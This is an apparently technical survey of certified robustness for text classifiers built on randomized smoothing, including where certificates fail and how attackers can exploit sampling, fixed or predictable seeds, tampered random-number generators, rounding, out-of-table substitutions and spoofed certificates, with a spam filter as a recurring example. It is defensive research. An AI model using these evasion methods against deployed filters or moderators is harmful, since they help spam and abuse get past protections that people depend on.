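On SST2, Zeng and colleagues report a median radius of one word at masking rates from 20% to 60%, and two words at 70% and 80%. But the true radius at 20%, 30% and 40% must be zero. Accuracy falls from 92.4% at 30% masking to 81.4% at 80%. At 90%, training failed because most masked copies had lost the few words that carry the sentiment.

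Zeng and colleagues therefore masked 30% of the words in their attack tests on SST2. They also masked 30% on IMDB and 15% on SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs. At those rates the classifier has no certificate for even one changed word, so any resistance it shows to the attacks does not come from the theorem.

### Does Text-CRS certify insertions and deletions?

*Text-CRS* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2023) aims to certify classifiers against synonym substitution and word reordering, insertion and deletion. It reports an average certified accuracy of 81.7%. Huang and colleagues left *Text-CRS* out of the *CERT-ED* comparison, arguing that its insertion and deletion certificates cover no edits once a text can be longer than two words.

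Text-CRS treats a text as a table with a fixed number of rows, n. Each row holds the vector of one word, and blank rows fill the space after the last word. Deleting a word turns its row blank and moves that row to the end, so the words after it all move up one place. The certificate has two limits, one on the number of rows turned blank and one on the total distance that rows move. The random copies come from shuffling all the rows and blanking some of them, and for a full shuffle the limit on movement is

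n × (p_A − p_B)

where p_A and p_B are the vote shares of the leader and the runner-up. Even with a unanimous vote, this is only n.

If an attacker deletes the first word of a 100-word text that fills a 100-row table, the other 99 words each move one place and the blank row moves 99 places. The total is 198, which exceeds the limit of 100. Deleting the first r words of an n-word text takes a total movement of 2r(n − r), which exceeds n even for a single word if n is above two. Huang and colleagues conclude that the certified number of deletions is zero. In *AdaptDel*, Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025) repeat the criticism slightly more softly, writing that such certificates typically fail to cover edits of any number.

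The arithmetic is correct for a certificate that has to cover every deletion. Zhang and colleagues define their guarantee more narrowly. It covers only changes that stay within the limits, and some deletions do. With a lead of 0.9, the limit on movement is 90, which allows the deletion of any one of roughly the last 45 words. The calculation also assumes that the text fills the table. If a 20-word text sits in a table of 100 rows, deleting its first word requires a movement of only 38, because the blank rows are interchangeable.

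The deletion certificate may be much stronger than either side claims. A full shuffle makes every order of the rows equally likely, whatever order they started in, so reordering the text can't change the vote and the certificate doesn't need to limit how far rows move. The only other effect of a deletion is that one row becomes blank, which the random blanking is meant to handle. By this argument, the weakness Huang and colleagues found is in the Text-CRS formula, not in the smoothed classifier.

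The same argument does not work for the insertion certificate. Here the program adds Gaussian noise (random numbers from a bell curve) to the word vectors, and the certificate covers changes up to a certain distance. An attacker who may insert any word can choose one whose vector is far from the vector it displaces. To cover every choice, the certified distance would have to be at least the largest distance between any two word vectors in the vocabulary. Huang and colleagues calculate that the values published for Text-CRS are smaller than this, which would mean that the certificate can cover only inserted words whose vectors are close enough to those they displace.

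It is also unclear whether the formula behind Text-CRS's synonym certificate applies to synonym substitution. Text-CRS ranks each word's synonyms by similarity and picks the closest ones most often, so "good" becomes "excellent" more often than "admirable". The certified radius counts steps in this ranking, but the formula is of the kind used for noise added to a number, where raising the number by one moves the whole distribution up by one.

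A certificate that counts ranks needs a proof that replacing a word with its synonym shifts the synonym list by one step, or a synonym table built to make this true. If the attacker replaces "good" with "excellent", the program draws its copies from the synonyms of "excellent", ranked by their similarity to "excellent". This list may not be the list for "good" shifted by one step. SAFER avoids the problem by comparing the two sets of replacements directly.

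### Certificates that go through another quantity

WordDP, which Wang and colleagues proposed in 2021, takes its guarantee from differential privacy, a theory developed to stop published statistics from revealing any one person's data. Differential privacy limits how much a small change to the input of a random procedure can affect the probability of any outcome. With privacy parameter ε, each probability can grow or shrink by a factor of at most e^ε.

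Applied to a vote, this means that the leader keeps at least e^(−ε) times its share and the runner-up's share grows to at most e^ε times its old value. The label is therefore safe if

p_y(x) > e^(2ε) × p_b(x)

With shares of 0.95 and 0.05, the leading class has 19 times as many votes as the other, so the condition holds for any ε below about 1.47. SAFER uses the difference between the two shares, whereas WordDP uses their ratio.

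The argument is sound for any procedure that has the privacy property. Wang and colleagues obtain that property from the exponential mechanism, which picks each candidate text with probability proportional to the exponential of its score. Computing these probabilities exactly requires a sum over all the candidates. There are far too many for that, so Wang and colleagues use a simulated version of the mechanism for actual predictions.

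The certificate then also depends on how accurate the simulation is. A program can draw candidates from a simpler distribution and weight their votes to compensate, but it must then account for the error in the weighted average. The standard confidence bound for counting yes and no votes does not cover that error.

CISS, the method in the 2022 paper on causal intervention, adds Gaussian noise to a learned representation of the text, a list of numbers that a neural network computes from the words. The standard result for Gaussian noise gives the distance this list can move before the label might change. With noise of standard deviation σ and vote shares of 0.95 and 0.05, that distance is about 1.64σ.

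An attacker changes words, though, and a single synonym might move the representation a little or a lot. A guarantee about words therefore requires a proof that no permitted substitution moves the representation further than the distance. Taking the largest movement from a sample of substitutions would repeat RanMASK's mistake, because the attacker may choose one that the sample missed. Interval bounds can provide a proven limit, but they get very loose in deep networks.

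Zhang and colleagues list CISS among methods with a certified radius, but do not mark its radius as "practical", by which they mean that it corresponds to a change in words. The missing mark is weak evidence about CISS, because they don't mark RanMASK's radius as practical either, and that radius is a number of words.

### When the noise depends on the text

Zeng and colleagues also tried a version of RanMASK that masks words more often when a language model rates them unlikely in their context, instead of choosing words evenly. The idea is that an attacker's replacements tend to look out of place. The paper uses this version only in attack tests, and the theorem does not apply to it.

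The proof for masking requires that any masked copy the original and altered texts can both produce is equally likely to come from either. This holds if the program picks positions uniformly at random. But if a language model picks them, its choices depend on the whole text, so changing one word can alter the masking probabilities of all the others.

Suppose a text has ten words and the program keeps one. The base classifier returns A on nine of the ten possible copies and B on the copy that keeps the last word. If the program chooses evenly, A has a share of 0.9, and changing one word cannot reduce this below 0.8. But if a language model sets the probabilities, an attacker might change the first word so that the last word seems much more likely than the rest. If the program then keeps the last word 60% of the time, B wins even though the attacker did not change that word.

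RSMI (Moon et al., 2023) raises the same issue. It combines random noise with masked inference, and it chooses which words to mask by how strongly they influence the model. An attack can change that choice, so a certificate would need a proof that accounts for the change.

This problem also arises with image classifiers. In *AdaptDel*, Huang and colleagues describe two image methods that use the standard certificate for fixed noise and then correct each new certificate using all the earlier ones, so the result for one image depends on which images came before it. A third method has a proof for Gaussian noise that varies with the input, but in practice the noise can vary only a little.

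*AdaptDel* provides such a proof for random deletion. Its deletion rate rises with the length of the text, so that longer texts keep roughly the same number of words on average as shorter ones. If that number is two, an attacker who adds five words to a 20-word text also raises the deletion rate for the original words from 0.90 to 0.92.

As in *CERT-ED*, the proof starts from the longest common subsequence of the two texts, but the probabilities of a shared copy before and after the attack no longer differ by one fixed factor. In the example, a shared copy with no words left is about 1.02 times as likely after the attack as before, while one with four words left is 0.38 times as likely. Given the lengths of the two texts and their deletion rates, the factor depends only on how many words remain, which makes the problem manageable.

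Huang and colleagues then look for the worst base classifier that fits the observed vote share. This is the classifier whose correct votes came from the copies that the attack makes least likely. When the deletion rate goes up, those are the copies with the most words left. The proof assigns the correct label to these copies first and continues until it accounts for the vote share, minus the part that might come from copies the texts do not share. It rounds against the defender when the numbers don't divide evenly. The total probability of the chosen copies after the attack is a lower limit on the correct label's new share. A similar calculation gives an upper limit for the runner-up.

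This works for any pair of texts and any rule for setting the deletion rate, but for an arbitrary rule the program would have to check every possible altered text. If the rate depends only on length, the program only has to check each combination of insertion, deletion and replacement counts. For two edits there are six combinations. The program computes the new length and deletion rate for each one and tests whether the leader's lower limit is still above the runner-up's upper limit.

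The variable rates increased the average certified radius over four datasets by more than 50% compared with RanMASK and *CERT-ED*, which use fixed rates. They lowered accuracy on unaltered texts by at most two percentage points. An implementation that follows the paper's printed procedure will be wrong, because the procedure returns the radius at which the test failed. The paper's explanation correctly gives the radius before that one.

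## Does the certificate cover the classifier that is actually run?

Even a true certificate covers only the smoothed classifier, while the user gets the answer of a classifier that approximates it by random sampling. Maho, Furon and Le Merrer (2022) write in *Randomized Smoothing Under Attack* that the certified classifier "does not exist in practice". The sampled classifier can give different answers to the same input.

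### How often the sampled vote goes wrong

With two labels, a certificate guarantees that the correct label keeps more than half of the vote on every text in the threat set, but the majority may be very small. For example, if a review has a 95% positive vote and every replaceable word has an overlap of 0.97, replacing 17 words can lower the positive share by up to 40 points, to about 55%, and the certificate is still valid.

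If the program draws 100 copies of that altered review, it will typically count 55 positive votes, give or take 5. About 13% of the time it will count 49 or fewer and return the wrong label. Another 5% of the time the vote will be tied, so the error rate is about 18% if ties count as errors.

An attacker who submits the same text again gets a new sample. Twenty independent submissions produce at least one wrong label about 94% of the time. A spammer who sends one message to twenty people makes these twenty attempts without extra effort.

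More copies help a great deal here. With 1,000 copies, a single vote is wrong about 0.07% of the time, and the attacker needs roughly 1,000 submissions for an even chance of success. But the certificate for this review covers up to 19 replaced words, and at 19 the guaranteed share is 51%. A 1,000-copy vote is then wrong a quarter of the time. No fixed number of copies is enough for every certified text, because the guaranteed lead can be arbitrarily small.

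These are worst cases. A real substitution rarely reduces the correct label's lead by as much as the theorem allows, and the attacker still has to find a text with such a small lead.

### Fixed seeds

Most programs compute their random numbers from a starting value called the seed, and the same seed always produces the same numbers. Researchers sometimes reuse random numbers to save time. *Incremental Randomized Smoothing Certification* (2023) stores the seeds from one certification and redraws the same noise to certify a modified model. Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, used the same noise for a whole collection of images, which cut the time per image from 31.7 to 9.9 seconds.

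A classifier with a fixed seed gives the same answer every time, so resubmitting a text achieves nothing. But the answer may be permanently wrong. The attacker can also submit a slightly different text from the threat set, and a long review has more variants than anyone could try. (Votes on similar texts with the same seed are correlated, so twenty variants may give less than a 94% chance.)

The situation is worse if the attacker knows the seed, because they can compute the copies in advance and change the word that appears in the most copies. Suppose a program keeps 4 words of a 38-word news item in each of 100 copies. Each word appears in 10 or 11 copies on average, but the most frequent one will typically appear in about 17. The theorem limits the effect of one changed word to 10.5% of all possible copies, but the limit doesn't apply to these particular 100. A defender should therefore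 keep the seed secret or choose a new one after the text arrives.

### Declining to answer

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* lets the sampled classifier abstain. The program uses the counts of the two leading labels to calculate how likely a split at least this uneven would be if both labels were equally common. It returns the leading label if this probability is at most alpha and otherwise abstains. For any input, the chance of returning a label that differs from the smoothed classifier's is at most alpha.

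With two labels, 100 copies and an alpha of 0.001, the program returns a label only if that label gets at least 67 votes. On the altered review with a 55% positive share, the negative label reaches 67 votes about once in 100,000 submissions. But the positive label reaches 67 only 1% of the time, so the program abstains on the other 99%.

| True share of the correct label | Copies | Plain vote returns the wrong label | Program with the rule abstains |
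|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 100 | 38% | 99.9% |
| 0.51 | 1,000 | 25% | 99.6% |
| 0.51 | 10,000 | 2% | 90% |
| 0.55 | 100 | 13% | 99% |
| 0.55 | 1,000 | 0.07% | 56% |
| 0.55 | 10,000 | almost never | almost never |
| 0.60 | 100 | 1.7% | 91% |
| 0.60 | 1,000 | almost never | 0.1% |

The rule therefore replaces wrong answers with abstentions, and the paper that introduced it warns that an attacker can force abstentions at a high rate. On ordinary photographs from ImageNet, a large image collection, the classifier abstained on 12% with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. Most of the abstentions at 100 copies were on images that the smoothed classifier gets wrong. Those rates don't measure abstention on inputs designed to split the vote.

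The harm from a forced abstention depends on what the system does next. If a spam filter delivers the messages it can't decide on, the attacker's spam gets through. If it sends them to a human moderator, the attacker can overload the moderator.

The same paper suggests a remedy, which is to certify a minimum lead instead of a bare majority. In SAFER's condition, this means replacing the zero on the right with a margin m:

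p_y(x) − p_b(x) − 2q_X > m

For a 1,000-copy vote to give an answer at least 99% of the time, the correct label needs a true share of about 0.589, which is a lead of 0.178. With that value of m, the certificate for the 95% review covers 14 replaced words instead of 19, but it also applies to the classifier people run.

### What the failure probability permits

Sampling error also affects the certificate, because the program has to estimate the vote share on the original text. Programs usually allow for this error with the Clopper-Pearson bound (1934). If k of n copies voted for the label, the lower bound is the smallest share that would produce k or more votes with probability above alpha.

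Suppose 950 of 1,000 copies of the 38-word news item get the correct label, and alpha is 0.001. The lower bound on the true share is then about 0.925. With four words kept, Levine and Feizi's method requires a share above 0.946 to certify five changed words and above 0.872 to certify four, so the program certifies four. Using the plain estimate of 0.95 instead, it would certify five. It would also certify five nearly a quarter of the time for a text whose true share is 0.94, which is too low for that certificate.

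The sample size also limits what a program can certify. Even if all n copies agree, the bound is alpha to the power 1/n, which is about 0.933 for 100 copies, so a sample of 100 can never support the five-word certificate.

The program must choose a label before it can compute the bound. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* uses a small first sample to choose the label and a larger, separate sample to compute the bound, as RanMASK does. If a program used one sample for both steps, it would tend to pick a label that appeared unusually often in that sample by chance, and then overestimate that label's share.

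The Clopper-Pearson bound's actual failure rate is usually below alpha, as Voráček (2024) explains in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*. He gives a version with an extra random draw that has a failure rate of exactly alpha and yields slightly stronger certificates.

Alpha applies to each text separately. With RanMASK's alpha of 0.05, a test on 1,000 texts could produce up to 50 false certificates on average. The average would reach 50 only if none of the texts deserved a certificate and all had vote shares right at the threshold. The real number is probably much lower, because a text well below the threshold almost never gets a certificate by chance, and an undeserved certificate may still be true. However, the certificates don't show which ones are false.

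*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* has a formula that corrects certified accuracy for this. If a program certifies a share C of m texts with the correct label, then with probability at least 1 − ρ the true certified accuracy is at least

[C − α − √(2α(1 − α) ln(1/ρ) / m) − ln(1/ρ) / (3m)] / (1 − α)

For example, with 1,000 texts, a measured certified accuracy of 87% and ρ = 0.001, the corrected accuracy is 83.4% for an alpha of 0.05 and 86.4% for an alpha of 0.001, so the correction hardly matters when alpha is small.

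The correction can matter when two methods are close. SAFER scored 81.16% on IMDB, narrowly beating the 79.74% of Jia and colleagues' interval-bound method, which involves no sampling. With an alpha of 1%, the formula lowers SAFER's result to 79.7%, which erases the lead. The corrected figure is a pessimistic limit, not a best estimate, but it is another reason to doubt that SAFER's lead on IMDB is real.

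The formula assumes that failures on different texts are independent. They aren't if the program reuses the same noise across texts, as Voráček and Hein did. They point out that each certificate is still valid on its own, but one unlucky set of noise could produce many false certificates at once.

A defender who wants all the certificates to be true together can divide alpha by the number of texts (a Bonferroni correction). This works even if the failures are related, and it lowers the bound only slightly. For 1,000 texts, an alpha of 0.05 becomes 0.00005 per text, and a unanimous vote of 5,000 copies then gives a lower bound of 0.9980 instead of 0.9994.

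### Certifying again until it works

Rerunning the program after a text fails certification raises the chance of a false certificate. Each run can certify a text that should not be certified with probability up to alpha. If that probability is 0.05, 14 independent runs give a 51% chance of at least one false certificate, and 90 runs give 99%. The same problem arises when a developer tries several seeds and reports the best one, or when an attacker keeps asking a public service to certify an altered text.

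Voráček describes alpha as a budget that the first test uses up. That leaves none for a second test, even if the first narrowly failed and a few more copies would have been enough to decide the result.

One solution is to plan the attempts in advance and split alpha between them. Horváth and colleagues, whose method Voráček uses for comparison, try up to four sample sizes, from 100 to 120,000, and give each attempt a quarter of alpha.

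Another is to use a confidence sequence, which gives a new interval as the sample grows. With probability at least 1 − α, all the intervals contain the true vote share, so the program can stop at any time. In Voráček's simplest version, the program recalculates the bound only when the number of copies reaches a power of two, and allows the k-th calculation to fail with probability α/(k(k + 1)). These probabilities never add up to more than α, however long the program runs.

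His other version uses an imaginary gambler who bets on each vote, at odds that would be fair if the vote share had a particular value. In a fair game, the chance of ever multiplying the original stake by 1/alpha is at most alpha. If the gambler does multiply the stake by that much, the program can rule out that value of the vote share. The program tests all possible values this way at once.

The betting method needed an average of 531 copies to decide whether it could certify an image at the smallest radius tested, compared with 1,976 for the method of Horváth and colleagues. The usual practice is to draw 100,000 copies of every image. Voráček's methods apply equally to text because they use only the yes-or-no votes. *Enhanced Estimation Techniques for Certified Radii in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) offers both the Bonferroni correction and confidence sequences for programs that average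 continuous values instead of counting votes.

### When fewer copies seemed safer

Maho and colleagues asked in 2022 how well the sampled classifier resists attacks in practice. They first had to redefine an adversarial example, because a random classifier may get the same input right once and wrong the next time. They call an altered input adversarial at level P if the sampled classifier disagrees with the smoothed classifier's label for the original with probability at least P.

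Maho and colleagues assume that attackers want an input that is adversarial at a level above one half. Such an input lies beyond the smoothed classifier's decision boundary, and therefore outside any valid certificate. But an attacker who can resubmit may accept a much lower level. The review with a 55% positive share is adversarial at level 0.13 against a 100-copy vote, and it lies inside the certificate.

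Maho and colleagues ran three attacks on ResNet-50, an image classifier from 2015, using 200 ImageNet images. The attacks saw only the final label and could make up to 2,000 queries each. They had to change the images by at least 30 times the certified radius. All three attacks did worse when the classifier used fewer noisy copies of each image.

The attacks use binary search to find the decision boundary. They take one image on each side, test the midpoint, and keep halving the distance. Near the boundary, a vote over few samples gives inconsistent labels, so the search ends in the wrong place. One attack then estimates the boundary's direction from that point, and it sometimes crashed because all the nearby images it tested got the same label.

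The result doesn't show that a small vote is secure. Using fewer copies doesn't move the smoothed classifier's boundary. It only makes the boundary harder to see, and Athalye and colleagues got around that kind of obstacle by averaging. Maho and colleagues don't describe adapting the attacks to the randomness. An attacker could repeat each query several times and take the majority answer. An attacker who has the model could search offline with 10,000 copies per query and submit only the final result.

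Their test of success may also make the defence look stronger than it is. To save time, they counted an input as adversarial at level P if a fraction P of its copies got a wrong label. At a level of 0.8, this requires 80 wrong votes out of 100. But a 100-copy vote goes wrong 80% of the time when the wrong label's true share is only about 55%.

Fewer copies help an attacker who resubmits, because a 100-copy vote gets the 55% review wrong about 200 times as often as a 1,000-copy vote.

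### Rounding errors

The theorems assume exact arithmetic, but computers store most fractions as floating-point numbers, which are rounded to a limited number of digits. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, searched for adversarial inputs just inside certified radii that rounding had made slightly too large. The attack succeeded on up to 23% of images of handwritten digits against simple linear classifiers, whose certificates should never fail. Under a stricter way of measuring distance, it succeeded on at most 0.16%.

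They also report a success rate of up to 21% against randomized smoothing, with an alpha of 0.1%. Voráček and Hein could not reproduce this and suspect that the attack exploited chance variation in the sampling. The smoothed classifier in that experiment seems to have taken a plain majority vote, and the attack evaluated it many times while refining each image. A wrong vote on an altered image doesn't contradict the certificate unless a vote with many more samples confirms it.

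Voráček and Hein give a clearer example, in which the certificate itself is false. Their base classifier looks at a single number x and checks whether subtracting 210/255 and adding it back gives exactly x. If x came from adding noise to 210/255, the rounding in that addition makes the check always succeed. If x is a noisy copy of 0, the check succeeds 46% of the time. With 100,000 unanimous votes at 210/255, the standard procedure with Clopper-Pearson bounds certifies a radius of 1.9. But 0 is only 0.82 away, and the smoothed classifier gives it the other label.

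The proof for Gaussian noise requires two nearby inputs to have many possible noisy copies in common. Rounding can remove nearly all of these shared copies. For a small colour image with 3,072 numbers, Voráček and Hein found that changing each number by at most 2/255 can reduce the chance of a shared copy to about 2 in 10 million. They built a classifier with 100% certified accuracy at radius 3 on 1,000 test images, although every image had an adversarial example within a distance of 1.

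A dishonest company could use this to fool a regulator, but it probably has little effect on ordinary models. When Voráček and Hein certified standard networks with a corrected procedure, the results barely changed. In one typical case, certified accuracy fell from 60.2% to 60.0%.

Noise on whole words avoids this fault. If a program replaces "good" in one text and "fine" in another with "decent", and the rest of the two texts is the same, the noisy copies are identical and no classifier can tell them apart. Voráček and Hein's repair gives images the same property by using random integers to draw each noisy pixel directly from a fixed list of values.

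Rounding can still affect the final calculation, but SAFER's overlaps are ratios of whole numbers, so a program can compute them exactly. Picking one of 100 words with a 64-bit random integer very slightly favours some of them. The chance that this bias changes any word in 5,000 copies of a 200-word review is below 1 in 100 billion.

Another of Voráček and Hein's warnings does apply to text. The base classifier's answer must depend only on the copy it receives, not on earlier inputs or answers. A classifier that returns one label for its first million calls and another afterwards would get false certificates. A text classifier that stores its answer for the original and reuses it for the copies could get them too.

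A program can also go wrong by shortening a long review before making the copies. BERT reads at most 512 word pieces, so a substitute that splits into more pieces than the original word can push the last word out. The altered review is then one word shorter, and none of its SAFER copies match those of the original. The program can avoid this by making the copies first and then shortening each one.

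**Gaussian noise on word vectors**, which CISS and the insertion certificate in Text-CRS both use, can leave the same kind of rounding trace as noise on images. The problem is harder to repair for word vectors because they don't start on a fixed grid. Voráček and Hein suggest rounding the input to a grid first, then reducing the certified radius by the distance the input moved. For 100 words with 768 numbers each and a grid spacing of 0.001, this reduces the radius by at most about 0.14.

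### Tampered random numbers

All these methods rely on the program's source of random numbers. Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023), in *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, considered an attacker who can alter it. Replacing the Gaussian noise with another distribution changed the certificates considerably but was fairly easy to detect. Changing one bit in every 64 inside the default generator of NumPy, a widely used software library, could make a classifier look up to 81 times more or less robust than it was. The altered generator still passed the randomness tests recommended by NIST, the US standards agency.

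This attack targets the way computers generate Gaussian noise, so the factor of 81 doesn't carry over to word substitution, but the weakness does. Suppose SAFER picks each replacement by dividing a random integer by 100 and using the remainder as a position in the list. If someone alters the generator to produce only even integers, the program can pick only words in even-numbered positions. The lists for "good" and "fine" may share 95 words, but a shared word may be in an even position on one list and an odd position on the other. The true overlap could then be close to zero, while the program still uses 0.95 in its calculation.

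An attacker who can only submit texts cannot do this. It requires access to the defender's software or a library it uses, and the theorems assume the attacker has neither.

A predictable generator is a smaller risk. NumPy's default generator is not designed for secrecy, and anyone who works out its internal state can calculate all the later numbers. An attacker would then know which copies the program is about to draw, just as with a known seed. Recovering the state from labels alone would be difficult, but a defender can easily rule it out by using a cryptographic generator, which is designed to stay unpredictable even to someone who has seen its earlier output.

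## What can an attacker achieve without breaking the certificate?

Even if the theorem is correct, the program applies it properly, and the sampled vote agrees with the smoothed classifier, an attacker can get a wrong label by submitting a text that the certificate doesn't cover. In some cases the attacker can also get a valid certificate for the wrong label, or use a certificate as a guarantee that a harmful message will pass.

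### Words outside the table

TextFooler draws on up to 50 neighbours of each word and has a looser similarity threshold than SAFER (0.7 against 0.8), so it can use words that SAFER's table leaves out. (Zeng and colleagues write that SAFER uses the same table as TextFooler, but the thresholds in the two papers differ.)

If the new word belongs to the same small group of connected words as the old one, SAFER's vote stays exactly the same, even though the table doesn't list the two words as synonyms. But if the new word comes from another group, the two perturbation sets don't overlap, so q_X is 1 and the theorem guarantees nothing, even if the attacker changed only one word in a 200-word review.

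BERT-Attack is harder to anticipate because it has no fixed table of substitutes. Li, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *BERT-ATTACK*, give the whole sentence to a BERT model and take the words it rates most likely at each position. They leave the original word in place because if they blanked out "cat" in "I like the cat", "dog" would fit just as well. The candidates depend on the sentence, so the same word can have different substitutes in different reviews.

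The model doesn't distinguish synonyms from antonyms. Li and colleagues removed antonyms with a dictionary, but only for sentiment tasks. They also attacked classifiers that decide whether one sentence follows from another, where an antonym can change the correct answer, so some of the attack's successes on that task may be texts a human would also label differently.

Ye and colleagues leave "out-of-list" attacks to future work. They mention a naive remedy of adding a placeholder for unknown words to every word's synonym set. Under SAFER's rules, the placeholder would connect every word to every other, so the whole vocabulary would become one group. Words now in small groups would lose the identical perturbation sets that make SAFER's certificates possible. Lowering the threshold to 0.7 would have a similar but milder effect, because it would merge some groups and push more of them above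 100 members.

### Can the defender know the table?

Zeng and colleagues object that defenders cannot dictate which synonyms an attacker uses. They are clearly right about real attackers, so SAFER's 87.35% is not an accuracy against attackers in general.

A guarantee needs a stated threat set, because otherwise nobody can check it. With a published table of allowed substitutions, anyone can look up each changed word and decide whether a failure contradicts the certificate. If the guarantee covered "all synonyms", the defender could dismiss every failure by arguing that the new word wasn't a synonym. Zeng and colleagues write that humans should judge whether a change alters the meaning, and no program can include that judgement in a proof.

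RanMASK also has a stated threat set, which limits how many words the attacker can change but not which words they can use as substitutes. Neither this set nor SAFER's contains the other, and which is more realistic depends on the attacker.

### Adding and removing words

No substitution-only certificate applies once an attacker inserts a single word, as Huang and colleagues point out. RanMASK's masking, for example, preserves the length of a text, so a 38-word text and the 39-word text made by inserting a word have no masked copies in common.

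Even if the length stays constant, two edits can change the word at nearly every position. If the attacker deletes the first word of a 38-word item and adds one at the end, RanMASK counts up to 38 changes, while CERT-ED, whose certificate covers all edits, counts two.

Adding a single space can put a text outside RanMASK's threat set. Writing "foot ball" instead of "football" replaces one word and inserts another, at least for a program that splits texts at spaces, but few readers would care about the difference.

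Huang and colleagues give an example from a collection of spam e-mails. An attack called Clare, which can insert words as well as replace them, fooled an unprotected classifier by adding two words to a message. CERT-ED labelled the altered message as spam, with a certificate for three edits. The original message was two edits away, within the certified range.

The label can stay the same even when the certificate is void. In the same paper, RanMASK withstood a word-insertion attack about as well as CERT-ED or better on all five datasets, even though it had no proof of robustness to insertions.

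### Going past the radius

An attacker can also change more words than the certificate allows. The table below compares the usual size of an attack with the median certified radius. The attack sizes are word counts estimated from the average text lengths and average percentages of changed words in Jin et al. and Li et al. The radii are from Huang et al.'s re-run of RanMASK with 90% of the words masked.

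| Dataset | Average length | Words changed by TextFooler | Words changed by BERT-Attack | Median certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 43 | about 9 | about 7 | 4 |
| IMDB | 215 | about 13 | about 9 | 2 |

Both attacks exceed the radius on both datasets, even though they target an ordinary BERT classifier. They would probably have to change more words to flip a smoothed one. So on a typical text, a RanMASK certificate does not rule out attacks of the size that researchers usually run. Huang and colleagues list the same limitation for CERT-ED, since attackers may make many edits. Attacks that paraphrase entire sentences can easily take a text far outside any of these radii.

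The more changes an attacker makes, the more likely the text is to read badly or mean something else. Li and colleagues used a separate model to score how similar in meaning the altered texts were to the originals, with higher scores for closer matches. On IMDB, where the attacks change a small fraction of each review, BERT-Attack and TextFooler both scored 0.86. On AG News, BERT-Attack scored 0.63 and TextFooler 0.57.

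### Choosing a text without a certificate

Certified accuracy is an average over a test set, but attackers don't have to pick their texts at random. With BERT, SAFER failed to give a correct, certified label to about one in eight IMDB reviews. An attacker who needs to flip one particular review will usually fail, but a spammer who can write a hundred different messages will probably find some that have no certificate.

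Zeng and colleagues note that masking cannot certify a two-word text, because if the program keeps one word, each word appears in half of the masked copies. Their AG News test set contains no item of ten words or fewer, so the published results don't show how well the method would work against an attacker who deliberately writes very short messages.

An attacker may also have no original text to alter. The theorems are about altered versions of a given text, but a spammer can write a new message from scratch. The certificate then guarantees only that similar messages would get the same label as the new one.

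### What a certificate on a received text means

Researchers compute certificates on unaltered test texts whose correct labels they know. A deployed program receives only the text, without the correct label or any indication of whether someone has altered it.

Suppose such a program labels a message as harmless and certifies that label against changes to up to four words. The smoothed classifier then gives the same label to every text within four words of the message. If "harmless" is wrong, either the attacker changed more than four words or the classifier was already wrong about the message before the attacker changed it. The program can't detect either case.

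With a synonym table, this reasoning also requires that the received word's list contain the original word. SAFER's table is symmetric, so it meets this requirement, but a list of the 50 nearest neighbours may not. For example, a rare word can have "good" among its 50 nearest neighbours while "good" has 50 closer neighbours. If an attacker replaced the rare word with "good", a certificate on the altered text would not cover the original text. The defender can fix this by counting two words as synonyms whenever either lists the other.

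An attacker who wants a certificate for a wrong label has to change more words than one who only wants the wrong label. Suppose the original text has a valid certificate for four words, and the altered text has one for four words with a different label. If the texts differed in only eight words, changing four of those in the original would produce a text within four words of both, which would need two different labels. That is impossible, so the texts must differ in at least nine words. TextFooler changes about that many in an average news item, but its altered texts wouldn't necessarily get certificates.

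### Spoofed certificates

*Breaking certified defenses* (Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein, 2020) introduced the Shadow Attack, which alters images so that they receive certificates for wrong labels. Against classifiers that use Gaussian noise, it looks for a change that makes the classifier give a chosen wrong label to as many of 400 noisy copies as possible, since a more lopsided vote gives a larger certified radius. Penalties keep the change smooth and limit shifts in colour. The result is often a gradual lightening or darkening of the image.

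In one example, the classifier labelled an altered image of a black swan as a hook and issued a large certificate. As Ghiasi and colleagues stress, such certificates are true. In this case, all the images near the altered swan do get the label "hook".

Their results only partly support their claim that the altered images had larger certified radii on average than natural ones. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour images, the average radius was larger at all four noise levels. At a noise level of 0.5, it was 0.65 for altered images and 0.47 for natural ones. On ImageNet, the two averages were almost equal at the lowest noise level, but the altered images had much smaller radii at the other two (0.38 against 0.61, and 0.64 against 1.04). To save time, they tried only ten of the 999 possible wrong labels for each ImageNet image, so a full search might have produced larger radii.

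Certificates that don't use random sampling have the same weakness. Ghiasi and colleagues also attacked CIFAR-10 classifiers that use interval bounds. For the larger networks at the looser of two tolerances, about 33% of the altered images received a wrong label with a certificate, compared with about 29% of natural images that received a correct label with a certificate.

A certificate for a wrong label also gives the attacker many other misclassified inputs, because everything within the certified radius is misclassified too. Dimitrov, Singh and colleagues (2020), in *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples*, therefore measure the strength of an attack on a smoothed image classifier by the certified radius around the altered image. In text, if RanMASK certifies a 38-word spam message as harmless under any single word change, then with a vocabulary of 50,000 words the spammer has about 1.9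 million other messages that will also pass. Many would be nonsense, but plenty would still be usable against a filter that blocks exact copies of known spam.

### Using the certificate as a guide

Certificates can also help an attacker find small changes. Cullen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Et Tu Certifications*, built an attack on this idea for image classifiers. It has two stages:

1. The certificate around the current image gives a distance within which no wrong label exists. The attack moves further than that, in the direction that shrinks the leading label's margin most quickly, and repeats this until the label changes.
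2. The certificate around the wrongly labelled image gives a distance within which the label stays wrong. The attack moves almost that far back towards the original image, gets a new certificate, and repeats.

On CIFAR-10, at the lower of two noise levels, this attack found the smallest change of any method tested for 87% of the images it could attack. Its median change was 0.83, compared with 0.92 for the next best method, and it took about a quarter of the time. The ImageNet results are harder to interpret because the medians include only successful attacks. The new attack had a median of 1.14 but succeeded on only 63% of the images, while the competing method had a median of 2.05 and succeeded on 82%. Some of the difference in medians may come from the new attack failing on the harder images.

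None of the attacks by Cullen and colleagues worked inside a certified radius, as the theorem guarantees, and they acknowledge that individual certificates stay intact. In their CIFAR-10 test, the typical successful change was 56% larger than the radius. Their attack did find smaller changes outside the radius than earlier attacks had, but their conclusion that the security of certificates is "illusory" if the attacker knows them goes too far.

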